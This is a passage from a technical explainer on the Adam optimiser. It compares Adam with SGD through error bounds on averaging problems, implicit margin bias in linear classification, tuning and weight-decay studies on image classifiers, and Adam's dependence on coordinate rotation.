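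The theorem assumes that no choice of weights fits the training data perfectly, which excludes many of the large networks used for image classification. Do and colleagues also stress that training may still succeed by reaching a loss close to the best one. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) extends the conclusion from the training loss to the expected loss on new data, again for both SGD and Adam. Neither result gives a reason to prefer one optimiser to the other.

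### How large the error is in practice

Dereich, Do and colleagues also bounded Adam's error on strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. They assume that the data and the parameters stay bounded. For large enough batches, the typical distance from the minimum is at most a constant times (1 − β2)/M, plus another constant times the square root of the learning rate. SGD's bound has only the second term.

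With β2 = 0.95 and batches of 32, the first term is 1/640. Ignoring the constants, it outweighs the second only when the learning rate is below about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. Most of the listed language models finish training at higher rates, though one finishes at 8 × 10⁻⁷. Such models also use much larger batches. With batches of 2,048, the learning rate would have to fall below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the first term to outweigh the second.

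On the data of 0s and 10s, with β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.95 and batches of 32, Adam would settle about 0.004 below the mean. That raises the average squared distance to the data points from 9 to about 9.00002.

The paper's simulations use problems with a single parameter. In one set, each data point is either −1 or 0.1, with probabilities that make the mean 0, and training lasts 600,000 steps while the learning rate falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The error shrinks in proportion to 1 − β2 and to 1/M, as the bound predicts, and simulations with data from skewed bell curves support the same dependence on β2. None of the simulations involves a neural network, so they don't show how much of a real model's loss comes from this error.

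There are reasons to expect very little error. It arises only if the gradients of individual training examples still differ at the minimum, so it vanishes when a network fits every example. Otherwise, it is usually smaller than the random movement that the learning rate causes.

Rare events are a possible exception, because a small absolute error can be large relative to a small probability. Suppose a classifier only has to learn how often one class appears, and the true rate is one example in 1,000. The gradient with respect to the class's score is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is present, so again almost all the data have one value and a few are much larger in magnitude. By the formula above, Adam's prediction is too low by about (1 − β2)/(2M), which is 1.6 per cent of the true probability with β2 = 0.999 and batches of 32. With β2 = 0.95, β1 = 0.9 and the same batch size,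 the error is roughly half the true probability, although the formula is only a rough guide when the class appears less than once in the span over which v averages. Batches of 2,048 reduce this error to below 1 per cent.

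## Linear classification, where Adam and gradient descent choose different answers

Adam's errors on averaging problems disappear when a model fits every training example, but models that fit the training data equally well can still make different predictions on new data. Linear classifiers are a clear example. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an example by a weight, adds the products into a score, and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero.

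*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) constructs a classification problem on which gradient descent and SGD make no errors on new examples, while Adam, RMSProp and AdaGrad can be wrong almost half the time. In the paper's neural network experiments, the adaptive methods also tended to do worse than SGD on new examples.

### One useful feature among many

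Each label in the problem is +1 or −1, with +1 slightly more common. An example has three groups of features:

- One feature is equal to the label.
- Two features are equal to 1 in every example.
- Private features are equal to 1 in that example and 0 in all others. A positive example has one of these and a negative example has five.

Only the label feature helps with new examples. The constant features carry no information, and the private features of a new example never appeared in training, so their weights are still zero.

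Training starts with all weights at zero and minimises the squared difference between score and label. With two positive examples and one negative, there are ten features, and the methods end at these weights:

| | Adam | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the label feature | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Weight of each constant feature | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Weight of a positive example's private feature | 1/4 | 1/6 |
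| Weight of a negative example's private features | −1/4 | −1/6 |
| Score of a new positive example | 3/4 | 5/6 |
| Score of a new negative example | 1/4 | −1/6 |

Both solutions give the training examples scores of exactly +1, +1 and −1, so both have zero training loss. But Adam's solution gives every new example a positive score, so it misclassifies all the new negatives. If negatives make up 49 per cent of the population, its error rate on new examples is 49 per cent.

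Gradient descent and Adam take different paths from the first step. The gradient for the label feature is three times as large as for any other, because all three examples push its weight in the same direction, so gradient descent moves that weight three times as far. Adam's first step moves every weight the same distance, so all ten reach the same size, λ. A positive example then scores λ + 2λ + λ = 4λ, and the negative one scores −λ + 2λ − 5λ = −4λ. All three examples are equally far from their targets, so the gradient keeps its original proportions and Adam keeps moving all the weights by equal amounts until λ is 1/4.

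More data helps gradient descent but not Adam. With 60 positive and 40 negative examples, gradient descent gives the label feature a weight of 0.97 and each constant feature a weight of 0.01. Adam still gives every feature a weight of magnitude 1/4. Wilson and colleagues state that SGD makes no errors if there are more than a third as many positives as negatives. Their algebra contains a small mistake, and correcting it shows that one training example of each class is enough.

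The proof uses the gradient over all the data, leaves out ε, and applies only when some solution with equal-sized weights fits the training set exactly. Wilson and colleagues gave each negative example five private features and each positive example one to meet this last condition. They argue that the example still resembles real data, which often have a few common, useful features and many rare ones that seem to predict the label in a small sample.

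Balles and Hennig argued in *Dissecting Adam* (2017) that the example shows a problem with using only the gradient's sign, not with adaptive step sizes in general. Adam, RMSProp and AdaGrad all begin with a step that keeps only the sign of each gradient component. Their own adaptive method, M-SVAG, begins with an ordinary gradient descent step, so it doesn't fail on this example. They note that this doesn't prove M-SVAG does well on new data.

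### Two ways to measure a margin

A classifier's margin is its smallest score on any training example, divided by the size of the weights. A score counts as positive when the example is on the correct side. Without the division, doubling all the weights would double the margin without changing any predictions. The Euclidean margin divides by the square root of the sum of squared weights, and the max-norm margin divides by the largest absolute weight.

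In the three-example problem, gradient descent's solution has a Euclidean margin of 1.41, the largest any classifier can achieve, while Adam's has 1.26. Adam's solution has a max-norm margin of 4, also the largest achievable, while gradient descent's has 2.

A larger margin of either kind does not guarantee better predictions. Suppose the only training example is positive and has features 2 and 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent keeps the two weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while Adam keeps them equal. A new example with features 1 and −1.5 gets a positive score from gradient descent's solution and a negative score from Adam's. Gradient descent is right if the true label depends only on the first feature, and Adam is right if it depends on the sum of the two. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) notes of this literature as a whole that knowing which margin an optimiser favours does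 not by itself show which optimiser does better on new data. *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems* (2018) revisited Wilson and colleagues' example and found in experiments that it held for various numbers of training examples, as long as there were more features than examples. Its title, however, is a caution against a general rule that smaller weights are better.

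Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score multiplied by the label. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, no finite weights minimise this loss, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always lowers it. The weights therefore keep growing during training, and the predictions depend only on their ratios.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on separable data converges in direction to the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin. The result holds from any starting point if the learning rate is constant and small enough. As the weights grow, examples with larger scores contribute a shrinking share of the gradient. An example with a score of 10 produces about 150 times as much gradient as one with a score of 15, and doubling the weights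 raises that ratio to about 22,000. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary move the weights, and these examples determine the largest-margin classifier.

This convergence is very slow. The gap to the best margin shrinks like 1/log t, so going from a million steps to a trillion only halves it. The loss falls much faster, roughly like 1/t, which may explain why a classifier can keep improving on new data long after its training error is zero. Soudry and colleagues also noted that Adam would have a different bias.

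Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam's max-norm margin converges to the largest possible value. Their theorem assumes:

- The classifier is linear and can separate the training data.
- Every step uses the full data set.
- ε is zero and β1 is no larger than β2.
- The learning rate shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that the steps add up to an unlimited distance.

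As the learning rate shrinks, the weights hardly move over the steps that m and v average. These averages then almost match the latest gradient and its square, so Adam's update approaches sign descent. Each weight can grow by at most about one learning rate per step, so the largest weight is at most about the sum of all the learning rates. The smallest training score grows at least as fast as this sum times the best possible max-norm margin. Dividing the smallest score by the largest weight therefore gives a margin that approaches the best possible one. If the learning rate falls like 1/√t, the gap between the two margins shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/4), which is far faster than gradient descent's 1/log t.

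Zhang, Zou and Cao tested this on 50 random points with 50 features and random labels. From ten such data sets, they chose the one on which the two largest-margin classifiers differed most, so the difference is clearer here than it would be on the other nine. Over a million steps, Adam's max-norm margin and gradient descent's Euclidean margin each approached its maximum.

In this general account, gradient descent maximises the Euclidean margin and Adam maximises the max-norm margin. Later work has found that whether Adam does so depends on the batch size, ε and the learning-rate schedule.

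### Batches of one example

*Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies Adam with one training example per step, taken in a fixed order, with ε still zero and a shrinking learning rate. In this setting, v follows the average of the examples' squared gradients, whereas with the full data set it follows the square of their average gradient. These can be very different when the gradients differ across examples.

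They first built data on which the max-norm bias disappears. Within each example, every feature has the same size, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4). Each example's squared gradient is then the same for every feature, so Adam divides all the weights' updates by the same number and no longer gives each weight its own step size. They proved that Adam converges to the largest Euclidean margin on such data if the loss goes to zero and the learning rate falls like 1/tᵃ, where 2/3 < a ≤ 1. Full-batch Adam still converges to the largest max-norm margin on the same data.

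On other data, single-example Adam can converge to a different classifier. With ten random points in 50 dimensions, it converged to neither the Euclidean nor the max-norm maximum-margin classifier, though it was closer to the Euclidean one. On four examples that each had one large feature and three of size 0.1, it converged to the max-norm classifier. For β2 close to 1, Baek and colleagues approximated a full pass through the data by a single update, the full gradient divided by the square root of the summed squares of the individual examples' gradients. Assuming that this simplified method settles on a direction, they derived an equation for that direction, and its solution matched their runs on random data.

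Applying the equation to Wilson and colleagues' construction, with logistic loss and 60 positive and 40 negative examples, reverses the original result. At the start, the label feature's 100 individual gradients have the same size and sign, so their sum is 100 times as large as one of them, while the square root of their summed squares is only 10 times as large. A private feature has just one nonzero gradient, so these two quantities are the same size. The label weight ends up about ten times as large as any other weight, and Adam classifies every new example correctly. With only two positives and one negative, the ratio is 5 to 3, which is too small, and new negatives still get positive scores. This is only an illustration, because Baek and colleagues' theorem assumes that no feature is exactly zero in any example.

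SGD favours the Euclidean margin at any batch size. Baek and colleagues proved that Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, approaches the largest max-norm margin at any batch size if its momentum parameter is close enough to 1. With 100 batches per pass, the proof requires a momentum of more than 0.9999, but 0.99 was enough in their experiment on the ten random points.

Their theory for general data covers only batches of one and the limit where β2 approaches 1. It therefore shows that batch size can change Adam's solution, but it does not predict which solution Adam reaches with a typical batch of 128 or 1,024 examples.

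### A positive ε and its long delay

As a classifier fits separable data better, its gradients shrink towards zero. If ε is positive, it eventually dominates Adam's denominator, and the update turns into gradient descent with momentum. Earlier proofs with a positive ε therefore showed that Adam maximises the Euclidean margin. Later researchers objected that ε is usually negligible throughout a real run, as Gronich and Vardi recount in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026). In Zhang, Zou and Cao's million-step runs, ε = 10⁻⁸ made no visible difference.

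In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) worked out how long the change takes and found two separate transitions. The updates first become proportional to the gradient, and the classifier starts moving towards the largest Euclidean margin only much later.

The single training example with features 2 and 1 shows why. In sign descent with ε added, which is Adam without its running averages of past gradients, each weight moves by α·g/(|g| + ε). Here α = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

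| Steps | What happens | Second weight as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | Both weights have grown equally, to about 6, and the gradients are about as small as ε | 99% |
| 11,000 | The first weight grows 1.9 times as fast as the second, close to gradient descent's ratio of 2 | 92% |
| 1.3 billion | The classifier is halfway to gradient descent's answer | 75% |

By the time the updates change, the weights are already large, so changing their ratio takes a lot of further growth. That growth is slow, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the score rises and the weights therefore grow only logarithmically with time. A larger ε shortens the delay. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the gradients shrink to the size of ε after about 3,000 steps, half as many as with the smaller ε, and the halfway point comes after about 600,000 steps, roughly 2,000 times sooner.

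Fan and Szepesvári proved the same pattern for Adam itself with the full data set, a small fixed ε and a learning rate that falls like 1/tᵃ, where a is above 1/3 and at most 1. At a = 1/2, the number of steps until the updates change grows like the square of log(1/ε), and the number until the classifier changes grows like some power of 1/ε, which they did not determine. At a = 1, the classifier takes exponentially longer to change.

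Fan and Szepesvári trained Adam on eight artificial data sets with 64 examples and 128 features each. With ε = 10⁻¹¹, the updates came within about 6 per cent of pure gradient steps, but about 83 per cent of the gap between the two kinds of classifier still remained at that point. As the classifier changes later, its predictions on new data can get better or worse. They connect this to grokking, in which a model suddenly improves on new data long after it has fitted its training examples.

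A shrinking ε can also hold the result between the Euclidean and max-norm answers. *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the memoryless update in the table, with an exponential loss and the full data set. Each step multiplies ε by e to the power −κα, where κ sets how fast ε shrinks. A κ near zero gives roughly the Euclidean answer, and a κ near the best possible max-norm margin gives roughly the max-norm answer. In the single-example problem that best margin is 3, and a κ of 11/6 keeps the second weight at 75 per cent of the first permanently. Wang and colleagues tried to extend the result to Adam, but their Adam runs did not stay close enough to the memoryless update, so they claim no theorem for Adam.

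### The learning-rate schedule

Zhang, Zou and Cao's proof relies on a shrinking learning rate, which lets v track the gradients. Because v can shrink by at most a factor of β2 per step, if the gradients shrink faster than √v can, the early gradients keep dominating v and Adam never comes to resemble sign descent.

In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (November 2026) worked out when this happens. They considered learning rates proportional to tᵅ and models whose score is multiplied by cᴸ when all the weights are multiplied by c. For networks made of linear or ReLU layers without constant terms, L is the number of layers. Deeper networks reach high scores faster because several layers grow at once, so v lags behind their gradients more easily.

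| Layers | Always max-norm | Max-norm if the gradient settles in a suitable direction | No general margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear classifier) | Any decaying rate | Constant rate | Only rates that grow faster than √t |
| 2 | Decay faster than 1/√t | From 1/√t to constant | Growing rates |
| 3 | Decay faster than t^−0.67 | From t^−0.67 to t^−0.17 | Slower decay, or constant |
| 10 | Decay faster than t^−0.9 | From t^−0.9 to t^−0.4 | Slower decay, or constant |

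The results assume training on the full data set, with ε = 0 and in continuous time, meaning infinitely small steps. They also assume that the loss goes to zero and the margin stays above some positive number. The max-norm result in the second column further requires the weights to settle in a fixed direction. The condition in the third column is that the gradient settles in a direction with no zero entries. It is an open question whether the max-norm bias holds without this condition.

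In the last column, Adam behaves late in training like gradient descent with a fixed step size for each weight, set by the early gradients. Adam then maximises a Euclidean margin in which some weights count more than others, and how much each one counts depends on the run. Gronich and Vardi proved that no single rule covers all runs of a deep linear network, which is a stack of linear layers. They showed that if Adam always ended at a solution that satisfies the usual optimality conditions for minimising some convex measure of weight size while classifying every example with a margin, that measure would have to be constant, and so would not favour any solution over another. This rules out the square of every norm, including the Euclidean and max norms.

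The proof uses two training examples. One has a very large first feature, so it dominates the early gradients. The network soon gives that example a high score, after which it contributes almost nothing to the gradients. How strongly it affects v depends on the starting weights, so changing only those weights can lead the network to any of a wide range of final directions on the same data.

β2 largely determines how fast the loss falls, whatever the learning rate. With a constant learning rate, the loss eventually halves about every 1,400 steps when β2 = 0.999 and about every 27 steps when β2 = 0.95.

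Gronich and Vardi tested the theory on three-layer ReLU networks that classified 1,024 handwritten digits as odd or even. With ε = 0, very small starting weights and training down to a loss of 10⁻²⁰, the networks had the largest max-norm margins when the learning rate fell like t^−0.7. The margins were small and decreasing when the rate was constant or fell like t^−0.1. In a second experiment, with ε = 10⁻⁸ and ordinary starting weights, the margins were similar to those without ε for most of training. Late in the run, under the two fastest-decaying schedules, the max-norm margin fell and the Euclidean margin rose. The schedules still ranked in the same order by max-norm margin, which fits the long delay that Fan and Szepesvári calculated for linear classifiers.

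### Which of these cases resembles real training

None of the theorems describes an ordinary training run, but those that set ε to zero are usually more relevant. Most runs end before a default ε of 10⁻⁸ dominates, and Fan and Szepesvári's delay means that the classifier would change slowly even then. The exceptions are runs with a deliberately large ε and networks that fit their training data so well that v falls almost to zero, as in Kingma and Ba's experiment on small photographs.

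Batch sizes in practice lie between the single examples that Baek and colleagues studied and the full data sets of the other proofs. Gronich and Vardi's last column is the closest match on depth and learning rate, since modern networks have many more than two layers and people often keep the rate constant or lower it slowly. Their results for this case give little reason to expect Adam to maximise the max-norm margin in a deep network. However, their proofs use the full data set, so they do not show which solution Adam would reach with small batches. Their impossibility results are also for linear layers, and researchers comparing small ReLU networks have found that Adam learns richer decision boundaries than gradient descent.

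Weight decay changes the problem further, because it stops the weights from growing without limit. According to Gronich and Vardi, Xie and Li showed in 2024 that if AdamW converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the optimality conditions for minimising the loss under a cap on the largest weight. The max-norm connection can therefore survive in a different form, with the solution also depending on the size of the weight decay.

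All the margin results apply to models that classify their whole training set correctly and then keep training. Image classifiers often come close to this, so a difference in margins could plausibly affect their test errors. Large language models never fit their training text perfectly, so we can conclude little about them from these theorems.

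## Image classifiers that do worse with Adam than with SGD

Wilson and colleagues followed their linear construction with experiments on neural networks, which helped to establish the view that Adam does worse than SGD on images. They compared SGD, SGD with momentum, AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam on four tasks:

- classifying the photographs of CIFAR-10, with a convolutional network of a type called VGG
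- predicting the next character of *War and Peace*, with a recurrent network
- parsing the grammar of sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-parsed text, by building each parse step by step
- parsing the same collection by scoring candidate parses from another system

They trained every network from five random starting points and, within each task, gave every optimiser the same number of epochs (passes through the training data). For each optimiser they tried at least five learning rates, and widened the grid whenever the best value lay at an edge. For Adam on CIFAR-10, the grid ran from 0.00005 to 0.005, and 0.0003 did best. They also tuned how the learning rate fell during training, but left β1, β2 and ε at their defaults. Where a task had development data, they picked the settings that did best on it. CIFAR-10 has none, so they picked the settings with the lowest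 final training loss.

SGD had the lowest error on CIFAR-10's test images, at 7.65 per cent. RMSProp was the best adaptive method, at 9.60 per cent, which is about a quarter more mistakes. The spread across the five runs was less than 0.2 percentage points for both.

This gap is partly a failure to fit the training data. The adaptive methods fitted the training images faster at first. From about epoch 50, SGD did better on the test images, although the adaptive methods still had lower training error. By epoch 100, SGD was ahead on both. The adaptive methods had stopped improving, and none of the ways of lowering the learning rate that Wilson and colleagues tried fixed this.

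The parsers are a clearer case of Adam doing well in training but worse on new data. On the first, Adam with its default settings and no learning-rate decay had the best training score but did notably worse on development data than tuned Adam. On the second, Adam had one of the best training curves and the worst development score. The differences could be small, however. On the first parser, SGD's best development score was 91.24 and Adam's was 91.11. Adam reached 91.11 after 6 epochs, while SGD took 18 to reach the same score.

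### Implicit bias

Wilson and colleagues argued that, among the solutions that fit the training data, adaptive methods pick ones that do worse on new data, as in their linear example. The parser results and the middle of the CIFAR-10 runs match this explanation, but the end of the CIFAR-10 runs does not, because by then the adaptive methods no longer fitted the training images as well as SGD did.

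If the explanation is correct and dividing by √v̂ leads a network to worse solutions, Adam should still do worse than SGD after everything else is carefully tuned, as long as ε stays small enough for the division to matter. Later experiments on the same network tested this prediction, though they were designed to study tuning.

### Weight decay

Weight decay applied as an L2 penalty adds (λ/2)·θ² to the loss for each weight θ, and so λ·θ to its gradient, which Adam then divides by √v̂. With learning rate α, the penalty removes a fraction α·λ of every weight at each step under SGD, but about α·λ/√v̂ under Adam.

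If two weights both start at 0.1, and their gradients average zero but have typical sizes of 0.1 and 0.001, Adam's penalty removes 0.0005 per cent of the first weight at each step and 0.05 per cent of the second, with α = 0.001 and λ = 0.0005. After 10,000 steps, the first has lost about 5 per cent of its size and the second more than 99 per cent. SGD would shrink both by the same proportion. If a weight has no effect on the loss, the penalty is its whole gradient, and Adam moves it towards zero by about one learning rate per step, whatever the value of λ.

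Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no value of the L2 penalty's coefficient λ makes the penalty equivalent to true weight decay, unless Adam divides every weight's gradient by the same number. They also showed that, for an optimiser whose divisors never change, AdamW's separate decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty that scales each squared weight in proportion to its divisor.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 26-layer ResNet, a convolutional network in which blocks of layers add their output to their input. They trained it for 100 epochs on a grid of learning rates and penalty strengths. Adam's best results with a penalty were about as good as its results without one, and clearly worse than SGD's best. AdamW's best results rivalled SGD's. This supports their account, because Adam got no benefit from a penalty that is standard when training image classifiers with SGD.

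They then trained a larger ResNet for 1,800 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.001. AdamW cut test error by 15 per cent relative to Adam, both on CIFAR-10 and on 32-by-32-pixel versions of 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. A version of AdamW that periodically raises the learning rate closed most of the gap to a matching version of SGD on CIFAR-10, and performed comparably to it on the shrunken ImageNet.

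AdamW's advantage was also larger when the learning rate fell during training than when it stayed constant, and it was largest with a smooth cosine-shaped decay. Ordinary Adam trained for 1,800 epochs at a fixed learning rate at best matched AdamW trained for 100 epochs on a smaller network.

According to Schmidt's tutorial, *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?*, conferences rejected the AdamW paper three times. The final review noted that earlier versions had lacked theoretical justification, but that many other groups had by then confirmed the improvement. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) found that Adam was more sensitive than AdamW to the strength of weight decay, and that both did worse as batches grew. Its experiments included a ResNet-50 and 100 training images per ImageNet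 class.

### Unequal tuning

Choi and colleagues argued in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that SGD ranked above Adam because of how the optimisers were tuned. In their view, a thoroughly tuned Adam can never do worse than SGD with momentum, because Adam can imitate it when ε is large. They defined an optimiser as an update rule and the settings one is free to tune, so Adam with ε fixed at 10⁻⁸ and Adam with a tuned ε count as different optimisers.

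"On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning" (Choi et al., 2019) reran Wilson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 code. With the original grid of learning rates and no other tuning, Adam and RMSProp again did worse than SGD. The paper then searched at random over the learning rate, the momentum of SGD and the ε of the adaptive methods, with 16 trials per optimiser in the final search range. After this tuning, SGD, SGD with momentum, RMSProp and Adam all reached nearly the same test error.

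The range of ε chosen for Adam was 10⁶ to 10¹⁰. At such values Adam is practically the same as SGD with momentum. The experiment shows that the ranking depended on tuning, but it cannot rule out Adam's division as a cause of its worse results, because the best settings effectively switched the division off. The same applies to the paper's best result on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 trained with NAdam, a close relative of Adam, reached 77.1 per cent accuracy with ε set to 9,475. The best published result with standard image processing was 76.5 per cent, from SGD with momentum.

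Another of their experiments is stronger evidence. In their own code, with the same VGG network, they kept every setting except the learning rate at Wilson and colleagues' values, including the L2 penalty of 0.0005. They made the learning rate fall linearly and used 50 trials to tune its starting value, how long it fell and how far. All the optimisers then reached the same test error to within the error bars, even though Adam still divided by √v̂ and its penalty still went through that division. When they also tuned the remaining settings and the penalty strength, every optimiser improved and none did better than the rest.

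The best values of Adam's ε spanned ten orders of magnitude across just four tasks, so a user who tries two or three values may easily miss the right one. Choi and colleagues recommend that anyone who can do tens of runs tune every setting. They used one batch size per task and expected their detailed findings to hold only for similar tasks and searches.

### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

AlgoPerf is the most demanding recent benchmark that includes image classifiers. It measures how long a training algorithm takes to reach a set score on data held out from training, on fixed hardware and within a time limit. Its two ImageNet tasks use a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which cuts each image into patches and processes them with attention layers like those in a language model.

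*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reported the first competition. Entries in one track could try five configurations per task, while those in the other had to work without outside tuning. Most entries were variants of Adam. An entry succeeded if it reached the target in at least three of five repetitions.

| Entries that reached the target, including the baseline | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
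|---|---|---|
| Five configurations per task | 1 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| No outside tuning | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Only one entry, Generalized Adam, succeeded on the ResNet-50, and it needed 97 per cent of the time allowed. Three others, including the baseline, reached the target at least once and otherwise fell just short. The organisers suggest that the search they used to set the target may have suited this well-studied network unusually well. Entries that train a vision transformer reliably can still miss the target on a convolutional network when they get only five attempts, and Choi and colleagues' guarantee requires a more thorough search than that.

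Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, scored 13 newer or updated entries on nine tasks. Each entry used the same configuration on every task, apart from the batch size. The ImageNet targets were 22.6 per cent error for the ResNet-50 and 22.7 per cent for the vision transformer. A new version of Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces the learning-rate schedule with averaging of the weights, came first, reaching the target on six tasks. An entry that was effectively well-tuned AdamW came second. Muon came sixth, but rose to first when the organisers made every target 12 per cent easier. Across tasks and algorithms, results were highly sensitive to the learning rate and momentum.

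Neither round included plain SGD with momentum, so AlgoPerf shows how well Adam's relatives do on images but not whether SGD does better. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) compared Adam and SGD directly in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*. They trained a ResNet and a vision transformer on ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with about 19,000 classes in their set-up, along with models of text, DNA and molecules. For each batch size, they tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimisers while keeping the total number of training examples fixed. They set β1 equal to β2 for Adam, so that each optimiser had two numbers to tune, and left out weight decay in the main experiments.

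The study measured final training loss, so it compares how well each optimiser fits the data, not errors on new images. SGD tended to do better with small batches and Adam with large ones. Adam overtook SGD at much larger batch sizes on images than on the other data, whichever network was used. SGD could beat Adam outright on the vision transformer, so convolutional layers don't fully explain SGD's success on images. Smaller design choices also mattered. Replacing the ReLU units with a smoother kind called GELU improved Adam's results relative to SGD's.

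Their theoretical model compares a sign-based stand-in for Adam with SGD that rescales each whole gradient to a fixed length. The better method in this model depends on gradient noise and on how sharply the loss curves, measured separately for each method in a way that suits it. A larger batch reduces the noise and can make Adam the better method, but for some losses one optimiser wins at every batch size. The CIFAR-10 experiments of Choi and colleagues and of Loshchilov and Hutter used batches of 128, which may be small enough to favour SGD. Setting β1 and β2 separately improved Adam's results when batches were close to a single example, so tying them probably exaggerates SGD's lead at those batch sizes.

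Schmidt summarises earlier work as showing that Adam does not tend to beat SGD on image benchmarks, but does when researchers make a few classes common and most rare. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues found that SGD did better than Adam on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, even though the classes in that dataset already have this kind of distribution. Their batch-size results may explain part of the disagreement, but neither source tests this.

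### How much of the original gap each explanation covers

The gap on CIFAR-10 was 1.95 percentage points. Tuning either the learning-rate schedule, or ε and momentum under the original schedule, was enough to remove it to within the error bars of the repeat experiments. The two effects do not add up, because each removes the same gap.

Weight decay could also account for much of the gap. If RMSProp's error of 9.60 per cent fell by the same 15 per cent, in relative terms, that AdamW achieved, it would be about 8.2 per cent, which would close nearly three quarters of the gap. This estimate is rough, because Loshchilov and Hutter used a different network and trained for much longer. The faulty penalty was also not enough to cause the gap by itself, since a better schedule removed the gap with the penalty unchanged.

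That leaves little for implicit bias to explain on this network. With a good schedule, Adam at its default ε matched SGD on new images, even though any bias from the division was still present. The bias may still matter under a poor schedule, or change which images a network gets wrong without changing how many. It might also explain the results on the parsers, which Choi and colleagues did not rerun.

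## Rotating the coordinates of a problem

Tuning closed most of the gap between Adam and SGD on images, but it cannot make Adam rotation-equivariant unless ε is very large. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024) prove in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* that applying any rotation to both the loss and the starting point rotates SGD's path in the same way. For sign descent and Adam, this holds only for rotations that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs.

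### What squaring loses

Suppose the gradient at the starting point is (3, 1). Turning the problem anticlockwise by 45 degrees changes the numbers as follows.

| | Original problem | Turned problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Squared entries | 9 and 1 | 2 and 8 |
| Sum of the squares | 10 | 10 |
| Sign descent's move, in learning rates | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

When the problem is rotated by 45 degrees, a rotation-equivariant method rotates its move by the same angle, from (−1, −1) to (0, −1.41). Sign descent moves by (−1, −1) on both problems, so on the rotated problem it moves 45 degrees away from the direction a rotation-equivariant method would take. Adam's first step goes in the same direction as sign descent's.

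Rotating gradients and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging them and then rotating the average. Squaring each coordinate doesn't have this property, because it discards the signs. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) both have squares of 9 and 1, but after a counterclockwise rotation of 45 degrees, the squares are 2 and 8 for the first and 8 and 2 for the second. The squares on the old axes therefore don't determine the squares on the new ones, so Adam's denominators don't rotate with the gradients. The sum of the squares is still 10, so a method that divides all coordinates by one number computed from that sum follows the same path, rotated with the problem.

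### GPT-2 in random coordinates

Xie and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 100,000 steps on web text. They ran Adam on the ordinary parameters and on randomly rotated ones. They also ran AdaSGD, which keeps Adam's running averages but divides every parameter's update by a single shared second moment. Adam on the ordinary parameters lowered the loss fastest. Adam on the rotated parameters did much worse, and was also worse than AdaSGD.

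A rotation leaves the loss's lowest value, steepest slope and greatest curvature unchanged. A theory that uses only such properties predicts the same speed for Adam with and without the rotation, so it cannot explain why Adam trains GPT-2 faster than SGD. The result does not depend on a single learning rate. All the adaptive methods did worse at half the original rate. At three times the original rate, Adam improved, rotated Adam got worse and training with AdaSGD failed.

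Xie and colleagues attribute the slowdown to curvature. In one step of sign descent, curvature can increase the loss by at most half the squared learning rate times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. Rotating the axes can change this sum. If a loss of two parameters curves only along the first axis, with curvature 1, its Hessian has one nonzero entry and the sum is 1. After a 45-degree rotation, all four entries are 1/2 and the sum is 2. With d parameters, a rotation can multiply the sum by up to d.

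They tested this on a quadratic loss with 1,000 parameters, tuning the learning rate for each rotation. The strongest rotation raised the sum from about 12 to about 2,600, and Adam's loss after 100 steps rose from 0.00002 to 0.0025. On GPT-2, they estimated that the sum at the end of training was 2.4 for ordinary Adam and 14.4 for rotated Adam.

Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, ran similar experiments on more kinds of network. At each step they computed the gradient in the ordinary coordinates, rotated it, computed Adam's update from the rotated gradient and rotated that update back. Rotating all the parameters together slowed GPT-2's training by 16 per cent and that of a small vision transformer by 96 per cent, but barely affected a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The ResNet result suggests that Adam gains little from the ordinary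 coordinates of convolutional networks, which would help to explain why SGD competes well there. However, rotation did harm a convolutional network in Xie and colleagues' short runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising Adam's final training loss by 11 to 41 per cent, depending on the batch size.

Maes and colleagues also rotated smaller groups of weights, and on the two transformers the damage depended on which weights they mixed.

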